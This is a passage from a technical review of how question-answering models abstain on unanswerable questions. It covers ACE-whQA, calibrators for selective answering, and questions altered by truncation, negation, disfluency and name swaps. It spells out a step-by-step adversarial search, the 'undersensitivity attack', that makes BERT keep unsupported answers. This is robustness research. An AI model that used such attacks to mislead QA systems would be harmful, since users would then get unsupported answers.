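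The evidence that these models answer more often when a question shares words with the passage is a correlation across test sets that differ in many ways. For example, a 700-word passage will contain more of any question's words than a 100-word one, and also more wrong candidates. High overlap may also mean only that a question is plainly worded. The models can't be relying on shared words alone, since crowdworkers deliberately kept the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 close to the paragraph's wording, and the SQuAD model still abstained on nearly three quarters of them. Still, the pattern suggests a risk outside the training data. A user who copies a phrase from a document into a question about something the document leaves out is asking the kind of question on which these models abstained least.

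### ACE-whQA: short questions about one sentence

ACE-whQA, a test set by Sulem and colleagues, scores answerable and unanswerable questions separately, which avoids the problem of the single F1. It draws on ACE 2005, a corpus in which annotators marked each event's trigger (the word that names the event) and its time and place if the text gives them.

The researchers selected sentence fragments that mention a time or a place. A program then generated a "where" question and a "when" question for each event. If the fragment gave the place but not the time, the "when" question counted as unanswerable. To get more unanswerable questions, the researchers added sentences that did not have to mention a time or place. They checked every question by hand for grammar and logic.

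They also edited sentences by hand to control whether each contained something of the type the question asked for. For a competitive question, they inserted a time or place, chosen at random from those in the corpus, and attached it to something other than the event. For a non-competitive question, they made sure the sentence contained nothing of that type. The resulting 734 questions fall into three parts.

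| Part | Number of questions | Sentence | Question | Correct output | F1 of a SQuAD 2.0 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 238 | She lost her seat in the 1997 election | When was the loss? | 1997 | 62.39 |
| Competitive | 250 | The same, with a trip to Mexico after the loss | Where was the loss? | null answer | 20.80 |
| Non-competitive | 246 | He was arrested for his crimes | When was the arrest? | null answer | 28.46 |

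The model was BERT-large, fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, with the threshold that gave the best F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set. On that set it scored 80.96 overall, 83.53 on answerable questions and 78.40 on unanswerable ones.

The two low scores are abstention rates, so the model abstained on 52 of the 250 competitive questions and 70 of the 246 non-competitive ones. It gave unsupported answers to the remaining 374, about three quarters of the total, compared with just over a fifth of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. In one case, it answered a question about when a man was arrested from a sentence that contained no date. Its F1 across all three parts is about 37, while a program that always abstained would get 68.

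The score on the answerable part is less certain than the others. Sulem and colleagues' published paper gives 62.39, but their poster and slides for the same work give 68.75, with the other two scores unchanged. The drop from 83.53 on the dataset the model was trained on is therefore either 21 or 15 points. Both are far smaller than the drops on unanswerable questions, which are 58 points for the competitive part and 50 for the non-competitive part.

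Models' scores on the dataset they were trained on have risen considerably since 2021. *SAGE-QA* reports an exact match of 94.24 on 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 development questions for a version of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on the task. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 71.39, and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.66 and 85.21. These models generate text rather than select spans, but part of what fine-tuning adds must still be the dataset's own conventions, such as where a span should stop and which questions count as unanswerable. When the two stronger models answered questions labeled "unanswerable", a language model acting as a judge found more than 90% of their answers supported by the passage. Good agreement with one dataset's labels is therefore limited evidence that a model will abstain correctly elsewhere.

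### What could explain the fall

The new questions differ from SQuAD 2.0's in several ways at once. Their passages are single sentences, their wording comes from a template, and half of the unanswerable ones lack the plausible wrong answer that every unanswerable question in the model's training data had. The threshold also comes from other data.

The design tests the last of these most directly. Competitive and non-competitive questions share the same passage length, template and threshold, and differ mainly in whether the sentence contains something of the right type, though the hand edits also differ. A model that understood the questions should do much better on the non-competitive ones. The BERT model did only 7.7 points better on them, and with about 250 questions in each part, that gap is at the edge of what chance could produce. This fits the idea that SQuAD 2.0 gives a model no practice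 in abstaining when there is no candidate answer.

It can't be the whole explanation, though. The model had seen some 43,000 negatives in training, with plausible wrong answers in the paragraph, and it still answered four out of five competitive questions. Those questions may also differ from the training negatives in another way: many SQuAD 2.0 negatives contradict a detail in the paragraph, whereas "Where was the loss?" asks for a fact that the sentence omits. But Lee and colleagues found that BERT-large still abstained on 71.7% of such "no information" questions in SQuAD 2.0. Unfamiliarity with this kind of question accounts for some of the fall to 20.8, but it's hard to see how it could account for all of it.

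The length of the passages could matter because a one-sentence passage about the right event closely matches a question about that event, while a SQuAD paragraph gives the model several sentences to compare. SQuAD questions are also longer, averaging 10 words, while "When was the arrest?" has four, of which only "arrest" identifies anything. If the model learned to abstain when a detail of the question conflicts with the text, a question this short gives it almost no details to check.

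The template wording is a less likely explanation. The paper's example, "Where is the loss?", is an odd way to ask where someone lost an election, and a model might fail to connect it to the sentence. But the answerable questions come from the same template, and the model scored 62 or 69 on them, so it could evidently interpret most of them.

The answerable part of ACE-whQA can't serve as a control for passage length in the same way. The loss there is only 15 to 21 points, but a feature common to all three parts could explain a larger loss on the unanswerable questions. A feature that makes the model more inclined to answer lowers the scores on unanswerable questions and protects the score on answerable ones. Short passages or short questions could have this effect. All the passages in ACE-whQA are single sentences and all the questions are short, so the scores can't separate either factor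 from the rest. Running the same questions with the surrounding paragraphs restored would test the effect of short passages, and rewriting the questions as full sentences would test the effect of short questions.

The threshold is the hardest factor to rule out. Sulem and colleagues report scores at a single threshold, which they chose on SQuAD 2.0. If the span's score generally exceeds the null answer's by more on one-sentence passages, the model would answer most unanswerable questions at that threshold, even if it still ranked them below the answerable ones. A new threshold would recover much of the lost performance in that case, but not if the model no longer ranked the questions well. AUROC would distinguish the two cases.

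More recent experiments show that both things happen. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B to predict whether a text answers a question. In one experiment, the texts were short scenarios, each followed by either a sentence with the answer or an irrelevant one. Within a scenario, the probes almost always ranked the answerable version higher. But with the cut-off from the training scenarios, their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on answerable and unanswerable cases, where guessing gives 50%) on new scenarios was only 63.8% for Qwen and 58.9% for Gemma. Choosing the cut-off on other scenarios, without changing the probes, raised these figures to 89.8% and 92.0%. The labels in this experiment were also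 easy to predict from individual words, so it isn't good evidence of comprehension. It does show that a misplaced cut-off alone can leave accuracy not far above chance, even when the ranking within each scenario is nearly perfect.

The same researchers found that the choice of training negatives also affects the ranking. On SQuAD 2.0, probes trained on unanswerable questions with their passages reached an AUROC of 0.947 for Qwen and 0.934 for Gemma, while probes trained on the same questions without the passages reached 0.923 and 0.904. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) adds that probes transfer most reliably between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same kind of reason, such as two sets of questions about passages.

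For ACE-whQA, the best clue comes from Sulem and colleagues' next experiment, which first trained models on sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. This helped a great deal with the non-competitive questions when the labels included "undecided", but much less when they didn't. Both versions used the same single-sentence texts, so practice with short passages can't explain the difference. The negatives in the training data seem to matter more than the format, though the experiment doesn't rule out a shift in the margin between spans and the null answer.

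### Abstaining when an answer is likely to be wrong

Developers often can't predict what data a model will be used on. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied whether a model can at least hold back the answers it is likely to get wrong. In selective answering, a system gives each answer a confidence score and shows only the answers that pass a cut-off. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Lowering the cut-off raises coverage and usually lowers accuracy.

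They trained BERT's base version on the first SQuAD, where every question has an answer. They then tested it on mixtures of 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from one of five other datasets: NewsQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SearchQA (quiz-show questions paired with web snippets) and HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several places. They used versions of these datasets in which every question has an answer. The model gave an exactly correct span for 81% of the SQuAD questions, 40% to 48% of the questions in four of the other datasets, and 18% of those in SearchQA.

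The obvious confidence score is the probability the model assigns to its chosen span. This score works well within one dataset but is misleading on a mixture of datasets. Answers with a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on the other data. A single cut-off therefore lets through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

The alternative was a calibrator, a second model that predicts whether the reader's answer is correct. Its only inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the proposed answer and the five highest span probabilities. Kamath and colleagues trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions held out from the reader's training and 1,600 questions from one of the other datasets, then tested it on a mixture containing a different one of those datasets. They averaged the results over all 20 pairings.

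| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's own probability | 48.23% | 21.07% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.67% | 26.68% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and one other dataset | 56.06% | 29.42% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 74.92% | 66.59% |

At 80% accuracy, the full calibrator lets the system answer 56% of the questions rather than 48%, or over 600 more of the 8,000 test questions. A calibrator trained on SQuAD alone accounts for 5.4 of the 7.8 points gained, and examples from another dataset add the other 2.4. The last row shows how much room for improvement is left, especially at the stricter setting, where the best calibrator reaches less than half of what is possible.

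Two other uses of the extra data did worse. Adding 2,000 examples from the other dataset to the reader's training data gave 51.75% coverage at 80% accuracy. This raised the reader's score on the dataset the examples came from (from 40% to 44% for NewsQA) but generally did little for the others. A classifier that detected unfamiliar questions and withheld answers to them reached 37.91% coverage, less than using the reader's own probability to decide when to answer, because the reader answers many unfamiliar questions correctly.

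The calibrator's training target leaves out whether the passage supports the answer. Kamath and colleagues used examples from NewsQA in training and TriviaQA in the test, then read 100 cases in which the system had abstained although the reader's answer matched the reference. In a quarter of them, the passage didn't contain enough evidence for the answer. TriviaQA's questions were paired with documents automatically, so some "answerable" questions have passages that merely mention the right name. Abstaining on these questions counted as an error in the experiment, although it was correct as reading comprehension.

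Transfer is still a problem in a current version of this approach. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a selector to judge the answers of Qwen3-14B, a language model that answered trivia questions from memory, with no passage. On TriviaQA, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among the answers from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with a calibrated version of the model's own confidence. They then applied it without adjustment to NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without passages. Their scoring rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and gives zero for abstaining, and the system scored below zero on the new questions, worse than if it had never answered.

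### Why predicting an error is different from noticing that an answer is missing

When the passage holds no answer, any span is wrong, so a perfect predictor of errors would abstain on every unanswerable question. Kamath and colleagues tested their error predictor, the calibrator, on 4,000 questions from the SQuAD 2.0 development set. They counted a question as unanswerable when the confidence fell below a cut-off, and chose the cut-off that gave the best score. The calibrator reached an exact match of 54.0, compared with 53.1 for the reading model's own probability and 48.9 for always abstaining.

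Training on unanswerable questions didn't help with the other task either. Replacing the reader with one trained on SQuAD 2.0 only lowered the calibrator's overall error measure on the mixtures of datasets from 18.47 to 18.38.

A reader trained on the first SQuAD has no null answer, so its softmax divides probability only among the spans in the passage. In the invented scores from the opening section, the question "When was John born?" led to a correct null answer because the opening token outscored "New York". Without the opening token, the same scores give "New York" a probability of about 41%, far ahead of any other span. This looks like moderate confidence in an answer, but it measures how clearly one span beats the others. A sentence with a single place name will produce a clear winner whether or not the question asks about a place.

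The calibrator's other features can't make up for this. Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 come with the same paragraphs as answerable ones, so passage length doesn't distinguish them. The plausible wrong answers also tend to be about as long as real ones. The calibrator was trained only on answerable questions, so it learned what failures on those questions look like. Those failures often involve long passages or several closely competing spans, and a question with one tempting wrong answer involves neither. Sulem and colleagues concluded that a model needs explicitly labelled negative examples to recognize missing answers.

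Selective answering and detecting unanswerable questions also require different responses to some questions. If the passage gives John's birthplace but the model is likely to pick the wrong city, the model should abstain under selective answering, but a null answer counts as a needless abstention on a benchmark such as SQuAD 2.0. A tool that searches contracts for a clause needs to distinguish "the contract has no such clause" from "the software may have misread the clause", because the user's next step is different in each case.

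Larger language models show the same division. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, gave five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters questions without passages, including some that no one could answer, and recorded the confidence of each answer. For the smallest model, average confidence on a standardized scale was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers to answerable questions and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable ones. Confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones but was similar for wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions. It was hardly better than chance at detecting false assumptions in real questions from Reddit, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58.

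Wagner used two cut-offs, one on answer confidence and one on a probe that predicts whether the question can be answered. The aim was to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and to let through at most half of the model's wrong answers to answerable questions. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a confidence cut-off alone kept 31% of the correct answers when it met both limits, while the two cut-offs together kept 75%.

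## Altering the question on purpose

When a model scores lower on a new dataset, it is hard to say why, because the passages, the questions and the share of unanswerable questions all differ. Several research groups have kept the passage and changed only the question. The table shows five such changes to "Where was John born?", asked of the sentence "John was born in New York".

| Change | Altered question | Output that fits the sentence |
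|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first word | "Where" | Unclear, though "New York" is a fair guess |
| Remove every word | (empty) | null answer |
| Negate | "Where wasn't John born?" | null answer |
| Swap a name | "Where was Napoleon born?" | null answer |
| Add a self-correction | "Where did John marry, no, where was John born?" | New York |

BERT models fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 usually abstain on empty and negated questions, as they should, though probably not because they understand the questions. They often return an unsupported answer when a name in the question is swapped, and abstain needlessly when the question contains a self-correction.

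### Keeping only part of the question

Sen and Saffari tested the five BERT models from their transfer experiment on shortened questions from each model's own test set. "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who was", then "Who", then an empty string. The passages and labels stayed the same, so a model's output counted as correct only if it was correct for the full question.

Each column of the table holds the F1 scores of the model fine-tuned and tested on that dataset.

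| Part of the question kept | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 75.6 | 58.7 | 73.5 | 33.3 | 60.1 |
| First half | 36.4 | 45.8 | 61.4 | 25.2 | 43.6 |
| First word | 22.8 | 31.8 | 50.3 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Nothing | 49.5 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 20.2 | 13.4 |

On four datasets, F1 falls each time the question is shortened. On SQuAD 2.0, it falls to 22.8 when only one word of the question is left, then more than doubles when that word is removed too.

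The score of 22.8 means the model abstained on at most about 45% of the unanswerable questions. Those questions make up 50.1% of the SQuAD 2.0 development set, and each correct abstention scores 1, so the rate would be 22.8 / 0.501 if the model got nothing right on the answerable questions. Any credit on answerable questions lowers the rate; an F1 of 20 on them, for example, would put it at about 26%. So with one word of the question left, the model returned a span for more than half of the questions labelled unanswerable, compared with roughly a quarter when it saw them in full.

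Some of these spans are reasonable. The input "Who" is the same whether or not the full question was answerable, and a reader who sees only "Who" above a paragraph about one person might well name that person. But one word is rarely enough to find the right answer, and a program that always abstained would have scored 50.1. Sen and Saffari wrote a simple program that returns the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when", the first place for "where", and the first organization, event or work of art for "what". It scored 30.0 on SQuAD 2.0, higher than the model. Part of that score probably comes from questions where the program found nothing to return, because the scoring script treats an empty output as an abstention.

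When the question is empty, every question about a paragraph becomes the same input, so the model can give only one output for all of them. If it returns a span, it gets every unanswerable question wrong, along with most of the answerable ones, which have other answers. The model scored 49.5, only 0.6 below the score for always abstaining, so it must have abstained on nearly every paragraph. If its few spans scored 10 on average, it returned them for between 1% and 2% of the questions. The QuAC model also abstained almost always. Its score of 20.2 on empty questions equals the share of unanswerable questions in QuAC's development set, which *RoR* (2021), a paper on reading long documents, lists as 20.2%.

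The NewsQA model behaved differently. It scored 13.4 with empty questions, whereas always abstaining would score about 8.8 on the same test set. It must therefore have returned spans for at least some articles, and probably for many, since one span can match only a few of the questions about an article.

It also scored much higher when given a single word of the question. Its score of 26.3 requires an F1 of about 19 on the answerable questions, even if it abstained correctly on all of the roughly 500 unanswerable ones. By the same reasoning, it reached at least 38 with the first half of the question, about two thirds of the 56.3 it reached with full questions. Half a question often contains the subject and indicates the type of answer, and a news article tends to have one main person and one main place.

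Sen and Saffari did not test why the SQuAD model returns a span when the question is a single word but the null answer when the question is empty. A likely reason is that "who" still specifies a type of answer, which most paragraphs contain, but includes no details that could conflict with the text. An empty question doesn't specify even a type, so nothing raises the score of one passage token over another. The training data contain no empty questions, so they don't determine whether the null answer scores highest in that case, and on NewsQA it often didn't.

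### Adding "not"

Sen and Saffari also negated every test question. A program changed "is" to "isn't" and "did" to "didn't", or put "never" before the main verb, so that "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who wasn't the Norse leader". They measured how often each model still returned its original answer (lower is better). The first version of their paper also gives the share of negated questions on which each model abstained.

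| Fine-tuned on | F1 on answerable questions, before negation | F1 against the original answer, after negation | Abstained after negation | Training questions with "n't" that are unanswerable | Training questions with "never" that are unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.5 | 2.0 | 97.9% | 85% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 46.8 | 42.0 | 55.5% | 31% | 48% |
| Natural Questions | 70.6 | 68.9 | 40.0% | 37% | 34% |
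| QuAC | 20.3 | 16.1 | 70.7% | 17% | 17% |
| NewsQA | 56.3 | 52.3 | 24.3% | 14% | 6% |

The scores after negation must cover answerable questions only, because a model that abstains on 97.9% of all questions would otherwise get about 49 points from those that were already unanswerable. Sen and Saffari compare these scores with the models' overall F1 and conclude that the other four models kept the original answer between 48% and 94% of the time. Comparing them with F1 on answerable questions instead gives a range of 79% to 98%, with NewsQA at 93%, so the negation had almost no effect on these models' answers.

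The SQuAD model's result of 2.0 may reflect patterns in its training data rather than understanding. A third of all SQuAD 2.0 training questions are unanswerable, but the share is 85% among those with "n't" and 89% among those with "never". In NewsQA, about 9% of training questions are unanswerable, compared with 14% of those with "n't" and 6% of those with "never". A model can therefore learn from SQuAD 2.0 to give the null answer when a question contains a negative word, but it would learn little of this from NewsQA. Learning this doesn't take many examples, since only 5% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 contain either word, or about 2,200 questions in a training set of 130,319. Such a shortcut would also explain the near-perfect scores that Lee and colleagues measured on SQuAD 2.0's negation questions.

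The test can't show when this shortcut fails, because it counts abstention as correct for every negated question. Real texts often answer negative questions. For example, a report might list the countries that didn't sign a treaty, and a model that abstains whenever a question contains "n't" would wrongly abstain on "Which countries didn't sign?" Some of the altered questions may have answers too, since anyone else in the paragraph would be a correct answer to who wasn't the Norse leader.

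The NewsQA model abstained on 24.3% of the negated questions. Since negation hardly changed its output, it probably abstained on about a quarter of the ordinary questions too, though only about 9% of them are unanswerable. This supports the earlier inference that the model loses points on NewsQA by abstaining needlessly.

### Removing words while the answer stays the same

Cutting after the first word is a blunt way to shorten a question, because the first word may not be the one that matters. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, let the model's own behaviour determine which words to remove. Their method, input reduction, starts with a question and the span the model returns for it. The importance of each word is

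importance of word i = P(span | full question) − P(span | question without word i)

where P is the probability the model gives to its original span. Feng and colleagues approximated this from the model's gradients, which takes one pass through the network instead of one per word. They removed the least important word, computed the importances again, and went on as long as the model returned exactly the same span. To find the shortest version, they followed up to five alternative paths at once.

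The reduced SQuAD questions had 2.27 words on average. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct span, "Colorado Springs experiments", rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Another question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and its passage gave the practice sites of both teams. The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, no reader could tell which team the question was about, but the model still returned the right site with about the same confidence.

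People struggled to answer the reduced questions. On 200 questions that the model had answered correctly, crowdworkers scored an F1 of 80.58 with the full questions and 31.72 with the reduced ones. When shown a reduced question next to one with words deleted at random, they preferred the reduced one only 53.7% of the time.

Basaj, Rychalska and colleagues (2018), in *How much should you ask?*, tested whether people used to typing keywords into a search box could query a SQuAD model the same way. They weighted each word of a question using LIME, which repeatedly deletes words from the input and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. They then removed words from the lowest weight up to find the shortest version that still got the right answer. The model still answered "sedimentary" when "What type of rock is found at the Grand Canyon?" was cut to "type". Of the questions it answered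 correctly in a set of 800, 32% could be cut to a single word, and 10% needed seven or more.

Basaj and colleagues attribute this partly to SQuAD's paragraphs, which are short and keep to one topic. A paragraph about the rocks of the Grand Canyon, for example, is likely to mention only one "type". But their results are a best case for keyword search. They weighted each word by its effect on the correct answer, which a user doesn't know, and they accepted any output that shared at least one word with the reference.

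Both studies tested DrQA, a reader that predates BERT, trained on the first version of SQuAD. DrQA has no null answer, so it had to return a span even for "did", and its confidence of 0.91 is only relative to other spans in the paragraph. Feng and colleagues point out that the model was never trained to lower its confidence on nonsense. Their experiment shows that a few words are often enough to select the span, but not whether a model with a null answer would return that span or abstain.

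The same habit appears outside reading comprehension. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) tested a model that answers questions about photographs. It kept more than half of its accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and about 44% when they deleted the whole question. When they replaced the subject of a question with an irrelevant noun such as "tweet", 75.6% of the originally correct answers stayed the same.

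### Swapping names: the undersensitivity attack

A fragment such as "did" is not something a person would ask, and it's unclear what a model should do with it. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, wanted altered questions that are still proper questions but that the passage no longer answers. They call a model undersensitive if its output stays the same when a change of meaning should have changed it. Their attack works as follows:

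1. Take a question that the model answers with a span, and record the span's probability. Questions on which the model abstains don't count.
2. Replace a name in the question with another of the same type, such as a country with a country. The replacements come from the Wikipedia paragraphs in SQuAD 2.0's training set, which supply 5,126 names per type on average.
3. Run the model on a random sample of the possible replacements, from 32 up to 256 of them, with the passage unchanged.
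4. Stop if the model returns the same span with a higher probability than it had for the original question. The attack has then succeeded.
5. Otherwise keep the five altered questions that gave the span the highest probability, and swap again, for up to six rounds.

At the largest setting, this allows up to 7,680 runs of the model per question (5 × 6 × 256). In one example passage, the Spanish capture Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, BERT correctly answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98%. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question, BERT gave the same answer with a probability of 99%.

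A variant of the attack replaces any word with another of the same part of speech, for example turning "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" into "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?" The table gives the share of questions for which the search found at least one successful change.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | What the attack replaces | Search | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | SQuAD 2.0 | Names | One round, 32 candidates | 34% |
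| BERT-large | SQuAD 2.0 | Names | Six rounds, 256 candidates | 54.7% |
| BERT-large | SQuAD 2.0 | Words of any suitable type | One round, 32 candidates | Over 60% |
| BERT-large | SQuAD 2.0 | Words of any suitable type | Largest tested | 95% |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD 2.0 | Names | Six rounds, 256 candidates | 34.5% |
| BERT-base | NewsQA | Names | 32 to 256 candidates | 34.2% to 37.3% |

The 95% success rate for word swaps is inflated by faulty questions. Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful attacks of each kind. Among the name swaps, 84% were well-formed questions that the passage did not answer or that needed a different answer, such as one asking when Tuvalu, instead of the United States, withdrew from the Bretton Woods Accord. Only 51% of the word swaps met this standard. Another 24% made no sense, 15% still had the original answer, and 10% had broken grammar. Multiplying the success rates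 by the shares of valid questions gives about 46% for names and 48% for words, so the two attacks are about equally effective when faulty questions are excluded. Both figures may be a little low, because a question with a faulty altered version may also have a valid one that the search never reached.

The success rates also depend on how many names the search tries. For about half of the questions BERT answers, the search finds at least one name that the model ignores. This doesn't mean that BERT would ignore any given wrong name half of the time. A user who mistakes one name for another makes only one swap, while the search tries thousands. The 34% success rate for a single round is closer to the user's situation, but it still counts a question as vulnerable if any of 32 names works.

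Training on unanswerable questions helps. The same single-round attack succeeded on 70% of questions for a model trained on the first SQuAD, twice the rate for the SQuAD 2.0 model. But swapped names are common among SQuAD 2.0's own negatives, so it is surprising that the model didn't learn to recognize them better. Lee and colleagues also found a low abstention rate for entity swaps.

The lower rate on NewsQA doesn't show that its training data protect a model better, because the NewsQA model is the smaller version of BERT and scored 54.8 F1 on its own test data, against 76.5 for the SQuAD model. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, did better than BERT-large on the same SQuAD 2.0 data, which suggests that model quality matters too. But BERT was also vulnerable on 90.7% of the questions where RoBERTa was.

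BERT was less confident in its original answers to the vulnerable questions, with an average probability of 72.9% against 83.8% for the rest. Questions that start with "what" made up 56.4% of those that resisted the attack but only 42.1% of the vulnerable ones. Welbl and colleagues suggest that "where" or "who" lets the model pick a span by type alone, while "what" often doesn't specify a type, so the model has to use the rest of the question. A model that answers any "where" question with the only place in the paragraph will give the same answer after the name in the question is changed.

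### Hesitations and self-corrections

Sen and Saffari inserted "really", "definitely" or "actually" before the main verb of each question, as in "Who really was the Norse leader". These words don't change the meaning of the question, so they should make no difference to the model's score. F1 nevertheless fell by a small amount on every dataset, including 6.1 points on SQuAD 2.0, 5.3 on NewsQA and 2.1 to 5.9 on the others.

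People speaking to a device sometimes start a question, stop and begin again. Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2021) built *DISFL-QA*, a test of such disfluencies, from the SQuAD 2.0 development set. Trained linguists saw a passage with all its questions and rewrote one of them so that the speaker first says something else and then corrects it. The new version had to keep the original meaning and sound natural. The linguists took the misleading words from the passage or its other questions, and left out "um" and "uh", which software can remove easily. A second group of raters judged 96.0% of the rewritten questions equivalent to the originals, and the linguists revised the rest.

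The resulting 11,825 questions average 14.6 words, compared with 10.3 for the originals. About 30% are restarts, such as "From which countries no tell me when were the Normans in Normandy?" Most of the others correct a name, an adjective or the kind of thing asked for, as in "What airport in the United States is the busiest no second busiest?"

Gupta and colleagues tested BERT, which selects a span, and T5, which generates its answer as text and outputs "unknown" for the null answer. Neither was trained on disfluent questions. The researchers also tested versions with no null answer, trained only on answerable questions. All scores are F1 on the 3,643 test questions or their fluent originals.

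| Model | Questions | Answerable | Unanswerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with null answer | Fluent | 83.87 | 70.55 | 77.46 |
| BERT with null answer | Disfluent | 40.97 | 75.97 | 57.81 |
| T5 with null answer | Fluent | 91.38 | 87.67 | 89.59 |
| T5 with null answer | Disfluent | 35.21 | 90.06 | 61.64 |
| BERT without null answer | Fluent | 89.63 | | |
| BERT without null answer | Disfluent | 78.88 | | |
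| T5 without null answer | Fluent | 93.71 | | |
| T5 without null answer | Disfluent | 80.39 | | |

T5, which is not a span extractor, has the most extreme pair of scores, 35.21 on answerable questions and 90.06 on unanswerable ones. (The paper also prints the 35.21 as 35.31.) BERT loses less but changes in the same direction, falling 42.9 points on answerable questions and gaining 5.4 on unanswerable ones.

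T5 scored lower on the disfluent questions mainly because it abstained on questions it could have answered from the passage. It did this 71 times on the fluent questions and 1,091 times on the disfluent ones, which is 4% and 58% of the answerable questions, if there were about 1,890 of them, as the scores imply. Wrong answers to answerable questions rose only from 150 to 168, and unsupported answers to unanswerable questions fell from 216 to 174.

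BERT lost 42.9 points on the disfluent questions when it could abstain by giving a null answer, but only 10.75 when it could not. So the hesitation rarely kept the model from finding the right span, and about three quarters of the loss came from the null answer outscoring that span. This split is approximate because the two versions of the model had different training data.

The disfluencies in Disfl-QA are harder than those in ordinary speech. Over 90% of its questions contain a correction or a restart, while over half of the disfluencies in Switchboard, a standard collection of telephone conversations, are repetitions, which are easier to detect. When Gupta and colleagues first cleaned up the questions with a tool trained on Switchboard, T5's overall score rose only from 61.64 to 65.71. Fine-tuning on disfluent questions recovered most of the loss.

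Newer systems appear to handle disfluent input better, at least in text. *VocalBench-DF* (2025) tested models that take speech directly as input. On disfluent speech they scored 0.82 on average, against 0.97 for people. A pipeline that transcribed the speech with Whisper, a speech recognition model, and passed the text to GPT-4o kept its accuracy when speakers modified what they had said. Small models still struggle. In *Mind the Pause* (2026), experts rated the answers of two models with 3 billion parameters from 1 to 5. Disfluent Hindi source sentences, rather than disfluent questions, lowered the ratings from 1.70 to 1.18 for one model and from 2.80 to 2.14 for the other. Neither study counts needless abstentions, so they don't show whether newer models still make this error.

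### Why the errors go in opposite directions

Swapping a name in the question made BERT answer when it should have abstained, while adding a self-correction made it abstain from answerable questions. Both BERT models were trained on SQuAD 2.0, and the way its crowdworkers wrote unanswerable questions can explain much of the difference between these errors.

A typical unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0 resembles an answerable one but includes a detail that doesn't fit, often taken from the same paragraph. A self-corrected question looks much the same. "Where did John marry, no, where was John born?" contains "marry", which the passage doesn't support, and a model can ignore the mismatch only if it treats "no" as cancelling the words before it. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that disfluencies make answerable questions look unanswerable to these models. Negative words have a similar effect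 because they occur mostly in unanswerable questions.

Shortening a question has the opposite effect because it removes words that might have conflicted with the passage. If only "Where" remains, the model has just an answer type to match, and nothing in the question conflicts with a sentence that contains a place. This would explain why the SQuAD model returned so many spans for one-word questions.

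Name swaps are harder to fit into this account, because a wrong name should clash. Two things may explain why it often doesn't. Crowdworkers chose names that suited the topic, so the training negatives contain nothing like "Robert Oppenheimer" in a question about a Spanish fort, and the model may give such an out-of-place name little weight. The attack also searches for names that BERT ignores, which makes any model that uses the name only some of the time look bad.

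The design of each test also limits which errors it can find. Welbl and colleagues started from questions that the model had answered and looked for changes that kept the answer. They counted a swap that made the model abstain as a failed attack, whether or not abstaining was right. Input reduction holds the answer fixed by definition. Disfl-QA could have revealed either error, since it scores answerable and unanswerable questions separately, but its distracting words were deliberately chosen to belong to the passage.

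Moving the threshold would not fix both weaknesses. On disfluent questions, a lower threshold would recover some of the answers that BERT withheld, because BERT usually still ranks the correct span highest, but it would also let through more unsupported answers. A higher threshold does little against the name swaps. A successful attack gives the span a higher probability than the original question did, so any threshold on that probability that accepts the original answer also accepts the unsupported one.

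Mudrakarta and colleagues found both weaknesses in a single image model that had no null answer. The model kept 75.6% of its correct answers when they replaced the subject of the question, but its accuracy fell from 61.1% to 35.5% when they put the irrelevant phrase "in not a lot of words" in front of the question. Both failures occurred because the model depended too heavily on generic words and too little on the noun that identified what the question was about.

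These experiments do not show how a BERT model with a null answer responds to a bare keyword such as "birthplace". Feng and colleagues and Basaj and colleagues tested a reader that had to return a span, and Sen and Saffari's one-word questions are mostly words like "who" and "what". Unlike those questions, a keyword has no question word to indicate the type of answer, but it does contain a detail that the passage may or may not match.

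## Questions left implicit by the people who ask them

People leave words out of a question when they expect the reader to know the rest. The missing words may be in the earlier conversation, in the passage, or only in the person's head. Of these sources, a span extractor is normally given only the passage.

### Follow-up questions without their dialogue

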